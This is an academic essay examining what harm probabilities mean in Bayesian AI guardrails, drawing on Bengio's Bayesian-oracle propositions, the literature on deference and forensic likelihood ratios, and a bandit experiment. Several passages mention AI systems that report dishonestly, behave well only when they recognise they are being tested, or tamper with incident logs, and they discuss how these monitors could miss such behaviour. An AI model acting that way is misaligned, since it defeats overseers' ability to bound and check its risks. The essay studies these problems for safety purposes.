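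Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. This is compatible with LawZero's safety argument, which is only that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. The theorem shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how probable it is. It also doesn't rule out training methods that examine a system's internal states as well as its answers, though these would need a reliable way to read probabilities from those states. On the other hand, the proof assumes that people and the machine divide the world into the same variables and that every question is unambiguous. Honest reporting would be harder to define and to guarantee for a system that uses concepts people don't have.

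### What a believing machine would settle

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and find a coherent internal state that represents the probability of harm as 2.3 in 100,000. Suppose also that the network uses this state in its other predictions and that its output accurately reports the probability. Then there is a reasonable case that the harm probability is the network's own credence. People could ask whether an output was sincere and use the credence to predict how the network would answer related questions.

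Showing that the machine has a credence would not show whether that credence is justified. A network with a prior of 0.001 for R would sincerely report a harm probability of 1.2 in a million, even if that prior were unjustified. Parker's distinction between owning a credence and being justified in it applies to the machine as it does to a developer. An assessor with a different prior would still need a reason to think the machine is better informed than she is, and she could have such a reason even if the machine had no beliefs. Whether anyone can hold the machine responsible is a separate question.

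People who rely on the number can also check whether it differs from the machine's internal estimate without first deciding what counts as a belief. If researchers found an internal estimate of 2.0 in 10,000 when the machine had reported 2.3 in 100,000, they should block the action and investigate, even if they thought the machine believed neither figure.

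## What does the probability mean if nobody believes it?

Suppose the developers chose the prior of 0.1 as a compromise, the agency accepted the resulting figure without believing it, and researchers found nothing in the network that counts as a credence. The guardrail would still compare 2.3 in 100,000 with its threshold, and the agency would still have to describe the figure on its certificate. If the figure isn't anyone's opinion, it is unclear what the agency would be telling people.

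### Positive probabilities for false theories

Statisticians face a version of this problem even when they choose every input themselves. Bayesian statisticians often give positive probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false, which Vassend (2018) calls the *interpretive problem* in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*. One of his examples is a formula relating the maximum wind speed in a tropical storm to its minimum air pressure. The formula has a few adjustable numbers, but it rests on physically impossible idealizations, so no setting of those numbers gives the true relationship. Similarly, linguists who draw family trees of languages assume that a language splits in two instantly and that the branches stay separate forever.

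Giving a positive probability to a hypothesis you know is false conflicts with the probability axioms, because you must give its negation a probability of 1, which leaves 0 for the hypothesis. A positive number therefore can't be your credence that the hypothesis is true. But a prior of 0 is useless, because no amount of evidence can raise it.

Nobody believes Theory S or Theory R, because nobody thinks the risk is exactly 1 in a million or exactly 1 in 100, or that it is the same for every action. The broad prior that Bengio and colleagues propose should make this problem less severe, since the many theories that a program can express might include a true one. A world model that people build from a shorter list of simplified theories can't be expected to include one.

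Adding a third theory, "neither S nor R", would not solve the problem, because that theory doesn't specify how likely harm is. Anyone who knows that S and R are simplifications would have to give it nearly all the probability. If it gets 99%, the probability of harm could be anywhere from about 2 in 10 million to over 99%.

Another option is to replace "R is true" with "R is the best theory available". Vassend objects that Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood. R gives the record of harmless actions a definite probability, but the claim that R is the best available theory does not. He also rejects the suggestion that models are neither true nor false and that statisticians should quote odds instead of probabilities. Odds of 450 to 1 between two such models are just as hard to interpret.

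### What to believe if the model held

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, concludes that the probabilities in such an analysis are the degrees of belief someone would have if they supposed that one of the theories in the model was true, rather than anyone's actual degrees of belief. He builds on Ramsey's idea that you judge how likely E is given H by supposing H and reasoning from there. If you suppose that a die is fair, you should give two sixes in two throws a probability of 1/36, even if no perfectly fair die exists. Similarly, everyone who supposes R must agree on the probability of 390 harmless actions in a row. They needn't agree on the prior, because supposing that either S or R is true doesn't determine how probable each one is.

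An agency that adopted this reading could write:

If either S or R were true, and R had a prior of 0.1, then anyone who had seen the record should put the probability of harm at 2.3 in 100,000.

Anyone who can do the calculation can agree with this sentence, but it isn't about the real system. It would be equally correct even if the action were certain to cause a disaster. Sprenger accepts that people need a further step before they rely on such a number. He compares the number to the result an engineer gets when she calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone. She knows that air resistance and the ball's shape also matter, and she uses her experience to correct the result.

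The agency might try to take this step by saying how likely the model is to be right. Suppose it is 99% sure that either S or R is true, and thinks the risk is 1 in 100 if neither is. Its overall probability of harm is then

(0.99 × 0.000023) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1.2 in 10,000, and the action fails. But if the agency knows that both theories are false, the model's figure gets a weight of 0 and drops out of the sum altogether.

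The agency needs a premise about how wrong the model might be for this purpose. The threshold is 4.3 times the model's figure, so the agency would only need to know that the model understates the risk by no more than a factor of four. Someone has to believe this premise, and nothing in the calculation supports it.

### Checking the model from outside

The statistician Andrew Gelman uses Bayesian inference to express uncertainty within a model, but not between models. If a model fits the data badly, he would rather expand it than lower its probability, so he would be unlikely to calculate a probability of 1 in 451 for theory R. He might instead replace S and R with a single model in which the rate of harm can take any value. If all rates are equally probable at the start, the result is 1 in 392, the same as Carnap's method gives with λ at 2, and the action fails.

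Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain what updating does when every theory in a model is false. The posterior tends to concentrate on the theories that best approximate the data, meaning those with the highest expected likelihood. They may not be the theories that predict best. The effect on the conclusions people care about can range from none to profound, so Gelman and Shalizi want people to check the model against the world using methods outside Bayesian inference.

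Suppose the true risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the threshold. In a typical run of 2,000 actions, one does harm, which favours R by about 10,000 to 1. The other 1,999 are harmless, and together they favour S by about 500 million to 1. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability of S approaches 1 and the harm probability approaches 1 in a million, 500 times too low. Comparing predicted with actual harms would expose the error, because after 10 million actions S predicts about 10 harms, but there would have been about 5,000.

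With this kind of check in place, the agency could write:

> Within our model, the harm probability is 2.3 in 100,000, and the model has passed the checks listed below.

The second half is about the world, and the agency could be wrong about it. To infer from the passed checks that the risk is low, the agency has to assume that the model would probably have failed them if the risk were above the threshold. A record of 390 actions doesn't support that assumption. Even if the true risk were 1 in 2,000, all 390 would have an 82% chance of being harmless. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 comparable actions.

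A false assumption can also do the most damage when the harm is rare, even if the model fits well elsewhere. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) illustrates this with a model that assumes a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose harm occurs when a quantity is at least four standard deviations from its average. With enough data, the developers can learn the average and standard deviation as precisely as they like. But their posterior probability of harm converges to 6.3 in 100,000, the figure for a bell curve, whatever the true distribution is. Other distributions with the same average and standard deviation put the probability as high as 1 in 16. A check would soon reveal a rate of 1 in 16 but would take much longer to reveal one of 1 in 2,000.

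### Closest to the truth, by what measure?

Even if every theory is false, one of them may be closer to the truth than the others. Vassend suggests reading the probability of R as the probability that R is the closest to the truth of the theories under consideration. This reading changes the attitude that the probability expresses, but unlike the repair he rejects, it still assigns the probability to R itself, which still makes predictions.

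People then have to say how they measure closeness, and Vassend argues that the right measure depends on their goals. Suppose engineers approximate the relationship between pressure and wind speed with a straight line, and know that wind speed changes only gradually with pressure. If they are designing a building to withstand storms, they want the line's largest error to be small, which rules out some very steep lines. If they cared only about the line's smallest error, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect, and steep lines would be more likely to cross it. The same background knowledge therefore supports different priors, depending on the engineers' goals.

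For S and R, the choice of measure determines how large the true risk must be before R is the closer theory:

| Measure of closeness | R is closer if the true risk is above |
|---|---|
| Ratio between predicted and true risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected likelihood | about 1 in 920 |
| Difference between predicted and true risk | about 1 in 200 |

If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, R is closer by the first measure and S is closer by the other two. A safety agency has good reason to prefer ratios, since it cares whether the risk is a hundred times higher than people think. It could write:

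> Our measure gives a 1 in 451 chance that R is closer to the truth than S. The probability of harm under whichever theory is closer, averaged over that uncertainty, is 2.3 in 100,000.

This is a claim about the real system, and it is quite informative with the ratio measure. If S is closer by that measure, the true risk is below 1 in 10,000, which matches the guardrail's threshold only because of the round numbers in the example. In general, the closest theory may not be close to the truth. Vassend argued in an earlier paper that Bayesians can make sense of one theory being closer to the truth than another, but have difficulty making sense of a theory being approximately true in an absolute sense. The agency would usually need a separate premise that the closest theory is close enough.

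The agency also needs a reason to think that Bayes' rule gives the right probability for its chosen measure. If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, more data would push the posterior toward S, even though R is closer to the true risk by the ratio measure. Vassend acknowledges that his reading might justify a different rule for updating. Until someone supplies that rule, the agency hasn't justified its figure of 1 in 451.

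Vassend's reading also makes it harder to separate facts from values. A legislature can set the threshold and leave the probabilities to the agency only if the probabilities don't depend on anyone's goals, and on this reading they do. A developer who measures closeness by differences and a regulator who measures it by ratios could rationally give R different probabilities on the same evidence.

Vassend argues that Sprenger's reading also faces this problem, because someone has to decide which of the imaginary worlds where S or R is true is most like ours. Any ranking of worlds by similarity gives a ranking of theories by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so Vassend regards the two readings as equivalent. Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, agrees with the basic idea but thinks the technical details need correction. Sprenger sees closeness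 to the truth as only one of several ways to choose a prior once someone has supposed that the model is true.

### Is it only arithmetic?

A subjectivist in de Finetti's tradition could object that all of these readings leave out somebody's willingness to bet, which is what connects a probability to the world. On this view, if nobody would bet on the program's output, it is only arithmetic and gives no more reason to fear or dismiss the harm than any other weighted average. Sprenger's reading seems to support this objection, since the sentence it allows on the certificate would be correct whatever the system did.

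Schwarz (2017) gives the strongest reply in *No interpretation of probability*. He proposes that the probabilities in a scientific theory need no interpretation. They help the theory to summarise a noisy pattern, and they can do this without being true or false. When physicists say that a tritium atom has a 50% probability of decaying within about 12 years, they aren't reporting a person's credence, because the law could hold even if nobody had that credence. He also doesn't think they are telling people what it is rational to believe, since it would be absurd to claim that physics had discovered norms of reasoning.

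If about 80% of a million coin tosses land heads, in no discernible order, a theory that gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss is simple and fits the series well. If only 70% had landed heads, a theory with a probability of 0.7 would have fitted far better. It would give that number of heads a probability of about 9 in 10,000, while the 0.8 theory would give it a probability with more than 12,000 zeros after the decimal point.

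On Schwarz's view, the theory itself is neither true nor false, but the claim that it summarises the tosses well can be true or false. People can believe that claim, test it and give it up. Someone who believes it and knows nothing else relevant about toss 512 should be about 80% confident that the toss will land heads. The 0.8 therefore gives people a reason to hold a similar credence, although it was not itself a credence.

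The subjectivist can fairly reply that this account again involves a believer. But this person believes a claim about the tosses, and can believe it without first having worked out a precise credence of their own. That seems enough to answer the charge that the theory's number is only arithmetic.

This defence works for S and R separately. If S summarises the pattern well, there will be about 10 harms in 10 million comparable actions, and if R does, there will be about 100,000. It works much less well for the figure that the guardrail uses. The corresponding sentence would be:

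> A theory that gives each action of this kind a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000 summarises the pattern of harms well.

This sentence is about actual harm and implies about 230 harms in 10 million actions, but the calculation doesn't support it. S and R both make a total near 230 extremely improbable, and the figure comes only from averaging their predictions. The weights in that average come from the posterior. Schwarz applies his proposal to likelihoods and says it doesn't directly cover the probabilities that statisticians infer from data. His reply therefore explains how the 1 in a million and the 1 in 100 can be meaningful without a believer, but not how the 1 in 451 can be.

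### The output as a piece of evidence

The philosopher Corey Dethier offers a reading that does cover posteriors. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods by both Bayesian and classical methods, so they can't all be credences or all be frequencies. He takes them to express only how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to a method whose scores are normalized, as probabilities are. The agency could then write:

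> By the best method available to us, harm scores 2.3 in 100,000 for compatibility with the evidence.

This is honest, but readers would still need to know what to do with the score.

One answer is to treat the probability as evidence. In the draft paper *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts* (2022), Dethier compares a climate model's output to an instrument reading. If a model shows 2.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles, scientists still have to decide what to infer about the real climate, which depends on how accurate the model is. They can't tell from a single result how much to trust it, but the spread of results across several models gives an imperfect indication.

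Dethier argues that much of the criticism of model-based probabilities concerns their use in telling policymakers or the public about research results. Climate scientists also use them as steps in longer arguments. For example, to estimate how much past warming is due to carbon dioxide, they need the pattern of warming it produces, which they get from models. If they treat one model's pattern as exact, its errors carry over into the final estimate. Methods that account for the spread between models have given more accurate and reliable results in tests on data with known properties.

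Keeping both theories can improve the guardrail's calculation in the same way. An engineer who settled on S because it was 450 times as probable as R would use a harm probability of 1 in a million in her next step. If she keeps both theories with their weights, she uses a figure 23 times higher. She doesn't have to believe the weights to see that dropping R would be worse.

Some philosophers say that each model shows only what could happen, not how probable it is. The agency could then write only that S and R both describe real possibilities, and it couldn't compare that statement with a threshold. Dethier replies that this approach discards useful information and does nothing to correct the models' known tendency to under-represent extremes. Even if scientists drew ten models at random from the full range of possibilities, they would have only a 40% chance of including an extreme whose probability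 is 5%. With the spread between the models, scientists can at least estimate what lies beyond their results. Such estimates matter for a guardrail against rare harms, but they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

If the agency treats the harm probability as a reading, its certificate could describe the instrument:

> The system returned 2.3 in 100,000. In our tests, it returned a figure below 1 in 10,000 for 99% of harmless actions and 5% of harmful ones.

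Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the actions the system proposes would do harm. A reading below the threshold then lowers the probability of harm to about 5 in 100,000, and the action passes. If the system had given such low readings to 20% of harmful actions, the probability would be about 2 in 10,000, and the action would fail. Both probabilities differ from the 2.3 in 100,000 that the machine returned. Williamson and Goldstein's method also treats the output as evidence, but it relies on the analyst's own expectations, while this method uses test results.

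Of the sentences that the agency could put on its certificate, this one is the most informative about actual harm, and people can check it without asking who believes the number. To draw a conclusion about a new action, they also need an estimate of how often proposed actions are harmful and a reason to think that the system's error rates in the tests will hold outside them. The testers also need harmful actions to measure the 5%. For something like an AI system escaping human control, they would have to use staged cases, and somebody would have to judge whether these are similar enough to real ones.

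## Can a probability that no one holds guide a decision?

An official who reads a harm probability of 2.3 in 100,000 on a certificate still has to decide whether the action goes ahead. She could adopt the machine's number as her own credence, in which case someone does hold it. Or she could follow a rule that bases the decision on the number and defend the rule by what it guarantees, without anyone having to believe the number itself.

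### Adopting the machine's number

*Deference* means setting your own credence equal to the number that a trusted source reports. The official defers to the machine about harm if, before she sees its output, her credences satisfy

P(harm | machine reports q) = q

for every value q that it might return. If she then learns that it has returned 2.3 in 100,000, and learns nothing else, that becomes her credence.

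Whether she should satisfy this condition depends on why she trusts the machine. In *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), Ned Hall distinguishes a *database expert*, who has more information than you, from an *analyst expert*, who is better than you at working out what information supports. A guardrail's network might be both, since it can train on more text than anyone could read and weigh more theories than anyone could list.

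A database expert loses its authority as soon as you know something relevant that it doesn't. If the official has read the incident report that was missing from the dataset, she should put the probability of harm at about 1.1 in 10,000, even if she shares the machine's prior. If she also trusts the machine as an analyst, she can add the report to its data and ask again. Her condition is then

P(harm | E, and the machine reports q on the basis of E) = q,

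where E is all the evidence she has.

Trusting the machine's analysis is harder to justify, because the analysis includes the prior. An assessor whose own prior for R is 0.5, and who knows the machine's prior, its two theories and its data, can calculate its output in advance, so the output gives her no reason to change her mind. If the machine used thousands of theories, she would learn something from its output, but she could still doubt the prior.

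A good source may also be unsure how good it is. *Deference done better* calls such experts modest and points out that, when applied to them, some of the usual principles of deference become inconsistent and others let you defer to someone you consider an anti-expert. A machine that gave some probability to its own training having gone wrong would be modest in this sense. The paper proposes that you defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather use their opinions than your own.

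This lets someone trust a source without copying its numbers. Suppose the machine returns 2 in 100,000 for 90% of proposed actions and 1 in 1,000 for the rest, and the official thinks the real risks are 6 in 100,000 and 8 in 10,000. Without the machine, she can't tell the safer actions from the others, so she puts the risk of each at about 1.3 in 10,000 and blocks them all. With it, the guardrail allows the 90% and blocks the rest. She agrees with every verdict, even though she thinks the lower number should be three times as high.

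She still doesn't defer in the paper's full sense, which covers any decision. If the threshold were 4 in 100,000, relying on the machine's numbers would let through actions she would rather block. But a guardrail with a fixed threshold is used for only one kind of decision, and trusting it for that decision is a much weaker commitment than sharing its credence.

### Taking over only the likelihood ratio

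An official who rejects the machine's prior may still want to use its evidence. If she knows that the prior was 0.1, she can work backwards from 2.3 in 100,000 to find that the data favour S by 50 to 1, and then apply this ratio to her own prior. An agency that publishes the ratio without a prior is asking its readers to do the same.

Forensic scientists have argued about a similar practice. Many of them, especially in Europe, summarise their findings as a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the prosecution's account is true divided by its probability if the defence's account is true. In principle, a juror forms prior odds of guilt from her own opinion of everything else in the case, then multiplies them by the expert's ratio to get her posterior odds.

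Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that Bayesian decision theory gives no basis for replacing the juror's ratio with the expert's. They argue that the theory is about a person's own decisions, not about passing information from one person to another. In the version that the statistician Dennis Lindley applied to forensic evidence, both the ratio in the formula and the prior odds are the juror's own.

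The two ratios can differ because a likelihood ratio usually contains some priors. "Not guilty" covers many possible stories, each of which makes the evidence more or less probable. To get a single probability for the evidence, someone has to average over the stories, weighting each by its prior probability. The expert doesn't know which stories the juror takes seriously or how she weights them.

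The ratio of 50 to 1 in the worked example depends on an unstated choice of the same kind. Suppose a reader thinks a risky action is equally likely to have a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 400. For her, the record of 390 harmless actions favours S by only about 5 to 1. If her prior for "risky" is 0.2, she should put the probability of harm at about 1.4 in 10,000 and block the action. With the published ratio and the same prior, she would have got about 0.51 in 10,000 and allowed it.

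Lund and Iyer also doubt that stating one's assumptions helps much. A trained reader can use a list of assumptions to judge whether an analysis is reasonable, but she can't learn from it what results other reasonable analyses would have given. They want the expert to state a criterion for a plausible model and report the whole range of ratios that such models can produce.

Their critics replied quickly, partly because the argument had reached a courtroom. *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that it came up in an Australian case 11 days after the article appeared. Gittelson and colleagues call the argument a straw man. They write that nobody has ever recommended that jurors use the expert's ratio in place of their own, and they agree that doing so would be indefensible. In practice, the expert explains how she arrived at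 her ratio and the lawyers cross-examine her. The jurors can then accept the ratio, reject it or adapt it. Gittelson and colleagues think the useful question is how jurors arrive at their own ratio, and they point out that jurors could hardly do so without hearing from the expert.

Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, a commentary with the same main title as the article it criticises, defend the ratio with an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Let x be the probability of the evidence on the prosecution's account and y its probability on the defence's, and suppose that the value of the evidence is some function f(x, y). Now add an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss in another town, which has probability θ on either account. The evidence together with the coin toss has probabilities θx and θy. Since the toss is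 irrelevant, the value shouldn't change, so

f(x, y) = f(θx, θy)

for every θ. Only functions of x/y have this property, so the value of the evidence must depend on the likelihood ratio alone.

Good's argument settles what form the answer should take, but not whose x and y to use. The reader who gets 5 to 1 and the machine that gets 50 to 1 both satisfy it. A later paper in the dispute, *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, likewise observes that likelihood ratios vary with the findings and competing claims one chooses to evaluate, so agreeing to use them doesn't remove the difficulty.

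Gittelson and colleagues' reply is convincing for trials, but it depends on cross-examination. A jury can spend a day hearing one expert and then make up its own mind, whereas a guardrail checks outputs as the system produces them, with nobody there to accept, reject or adapt each ratio.

### Allowing for a missing theory

Even an official who shares the machine's prior shouldn't adopt its number if she thinks that it may have overlooked something. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific reports on catastrophic risks. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

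P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For the guardrail, suppose the official has a credence of 5% that the model omits a true theory on which the action has a 1 in 100 chance of doing harm. Her probability of harm is

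(0.95 × 0.000023) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00052,

or about 5.2 in 10,000, and she should block the action. To let it pass, she would need a credence in the omission below about 0.8%. Her own allowance for error supplies 5.0 of the 5.2, so if the machine had returned zero she would still have blocked the action. She has a credence that can guide her decision, but very little of it comes from the machine.

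Ord and colleagues ask only that theories and models be *adequate*, meaning that they predict the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires. A theory can meet this standard without being exactly true, as Newtonian mechanics does for many purposes. The supposition that the machine's model is adequate could well be correct, unlike the supposition that S or R is exactly true.

They say an argument can fail in three ways: its background theory may be inadequate, its model may be inadequate even though the theory is adequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. For the guardrail, the calculation includes the network's approximation of the target posterior. If the probability of harm given any of these failures were 1 in 100, the official would have to block the action once the probability of each failure exceeded about 1 in 390.

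That is a demanding standard. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, and Ord and colleagues consider one mistake in a thousand a reasonable guess for a simple calculation in a risk assessment. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Retractions are only a lower bound on serious errors, and the rate may differ in physics or computer science. But physicists make such mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

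A case from particle physics is a closer parallel to a guardrail because the stated probabilities were tiny. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have had a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the risk it calculated. The argument did contain a gap. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion a year.

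Lawyers have taken up the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned a probability below 10^-40 that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would cause disaster. If there were one chance in a trillion that his argument was flawed, and one chance in a trillion of disaster if it was, the probability of disaster would be about 10^-24, or 10^16 times his figure. The exact value of a figure as small as his makes no practical difference to what a court should believe.

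When the reported probability is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, the true risk could just as easily be lower than the reported one.

A more serious worry is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. Such cancelling affects LawZero's guardrail, which uses the rise in the log-odds of harm. Suppose the machine's estimates are 2.3 in 100,000 for going ahead and 1 in a million for holding back, a 23-fold increase. If the official adds the same allowance of 5 in 10,000 to both, the increase shrinks to about 4%, and a guardrail that uses only the increase becomes *less* likely to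 block the action. An allowance for missing theories makes such a guardrail more cautious only if those theories imply that the action causes the harm.

The allowance can shrink if other people check the argument. In their safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each needed only if the earlier ones failed. If the official had a second, independent argument for the guardrail's conclusion, also with a 5% chance of failing, both would fail only 0.25% of the time. Her probability of harm would fall to about 4.8 in 100,000 and the action would pass. But two networks that share a dataset and a prior wouldn't count as independent, because any theory the prior left out would be missing from both.

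### How many harmless trials would be enough?

The official could instead look at the machine's record. If the machine were well calibrated, about 2.3 in 100,000 of the actions to which it gave that probability would do harm, and she could defer to it without having an opinion about its prior. But she would expect only one harm in about 43,000 such actions, so she would have to watch several times that many to learn whether the probability was accurate.

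She might settle for showing that the risk is below the threshold. If an action's risk is p, the probability that n independent trials are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so 30,000 trials without harm support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below the threshold. If one trial does harm, the number needed rises to about 47,000. When no trial does harm, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the risk to be excluded. A limit of 1 in a million therefore requires about 3 million harmless trials, while the 390 harmless actions in the worked example exclude only risks above about 1 in 130.

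Running 30,000 trials back to back takes three weeks if each lasts a minute and 82 years if each lasts a day. "95% confidence" means that if the risk were 1 in 10,000 or more, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. How sure the official should be that the risk is lower than that still depends on her prior, so it need not be 95%.

She may need fewer trials if she only wants to deal with the missing theory. Suppose that theory gives every action of this kind a risk of 1 in 100. About 170 more harmless actions would then reduce her credence in it far enough for the proposed action to pass. But the missing theory might instead be that the system behaves well in trials and badly elsewhere. Bengio warns in the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that AI systems could recognise that people are testing them and have a temporary incentive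 to behave appropriately. A theory of that kind makes a clean record as probable as S does, so no number of harmless trials would count against it.

### A rule with a guarantee

Even if nobody can justify adopting the number, people might still be able to justify a rule for using it. An agency can accept a number for a purpose without believing it, but it then needs some other reason to expect good results. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to supply one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which predates LawZero's present design. They ask whether people can place an upper limit on the true probability of harm using only quantities a machine could calculate from data.

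They begin by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' opinions, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the mathematical versions of this idea use the posterior to decide which theories to consider.

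Proposition 3.3 covers data that arrive as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory assigns to the action. It then picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. According to the proposition, after enough data, this number is never lower than the true probability.

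If there are at most countably many theories, all different, and the true one has a positive prior, it will eventually have the highest posterior. If another theory then has a larger product of posterior and harm probability, it must give harm a higher probability than the true theory does, because its posterior is lower.

In the worked example, R has a posterior of 1/451 and gives harm a probability of 1 in 100, for a product of about 2.2 in 100,000. The product for S is about 1 in a million, so the guardrail uses R's figure of 1 in 100 and blocks the action, although R is 450 times less probable than S. S's product would exceed R's only after about 700 harmless actions in a row. If R were true, a run that long would have a probability of about 1 in 1,100, compared with 9% for the run of 240 that satisfies the guardrail when it averages the theories.

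This rule is more cautious, but Proposition 3.3 doesn't specify how much data is needed, so nobody can tell from it whether 700 actions are enough. The assumption about the data is also unrealistic, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because an AI system's choices affect what it later observes.

Proposition 4.5 doesn't need that assumption. It relies on the fact that if the true theory generates the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ the theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This is because 1 divided by that posterior doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Suppose R is true and has a prior of 0.1, so the price starts at 10. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 1,000, an investor could buy at 10, wait to sell at 1,000, and expect to make money.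 So the chance that R's posterior ever falls to 0.001 is at most 1%.

The guardrail next selects a plausible set of theories. It ranks them by posterior, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories. For the action under consideration, the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. Proposition 4.5 states that if

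α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure, at any time or for any action.

R's posterior after 390 harmless actions is about 0.0022, so the choice of α determines the verdict:

| α | Is R in the set? | Harm probability used | Verdict | If R is true, chance of ever dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | yes | 1 in 100 | block | at most 1% |
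| 0.01 | no | 1 in a million | pass | at most 10% |

These limits are close to the real chances. With α at 0.01, R drops out after 239 harmless actions in a row, which would happen about 9% of the time if R were true. With α at 0.001, it drops out after 469, which would happen about 0.9% of the time.

Nobody has to believe either figure the guardrail uses. An official who relies on a figure of 1 in 100 may be almost certain that the risk is far lower. She is committed only to the claim that a guardrail of this design will rarely underestimate the risk.

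The rule also helps when the data can't distinguish a theory that predicts harms from one that predicts only entries in an incident log. A guardrail that averages the two theories may give more weight to the wrong one. But if α is small enough, the plausible set very probably contains both for as long as the recording works, and the guardrail uses whichever gives the higher probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the theory about real harms counts tampering with the log as a harm, the system could avoid ever tampering with it.

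### Who vouches for the prior on the true theory?

The designers can choose α and δ, but the condition in Proposition 4.5 also depends on the prior of the true theory, and they don't know which theory is true. Somebody has to assert that the true theory, whichever it is, started with at least a certain prior. In the worked example that minimum is 0.1, provided that either S or R is true. If the designers had given R a prior of 0.001 and kept α at 0.001, δ would have to be greater than 1. The proposition would then give no guarantee in the case that matters, where R is true.

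With a prior over all the theories that a program can express, the minimum could be extremely small. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 1 in 10^30. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, α would have to be below about 1 in 10^32. If the plausible set includes theories this improbable, some of them may well imply that almost any action is dangerous, and the guardrail would then block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list this danger first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

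In one respect, though, a minimum prior is easier to take responsibility for than a harm probability. It concerns the list of theories rather than any particular action, so a team could spend months working on it and then apply it to every output.

Bengio says in his blog post that the results assume a "sufficiently broad prior", but it is hard to find evidence that a prior is broad enough. He welcomes the fact that estimates of the posterior improve with more computing power, without needing unlimited data. However, the designers can't use more computing power to find out how much prior probability they gave to the true theory. They can calculate the prior of any theory someone shows them, but the theory they most need to check may be one that nobody has thought of.

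The true theory may also be missing from the list. Its prior is then zero, and Proposition 4.5 doesn't apply. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, can take its place. The result then limits the harm that the closest theory predicts, which may not be the harm that occurs. If the true risk were 1 in 2,000, for example, the closest theory by this measure would be S, so the guardrail's figure would eventually be far too low.

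### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried these guardrails in a simulated game in which they could calculate the posteriors exactly. The game is a "bandit", named after the slot machine, with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by giving each the same probability. It updates these probabilities using the rewards it receives, and tends to choose arms with a high expected reward.

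If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. This imitates cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several thresholds.

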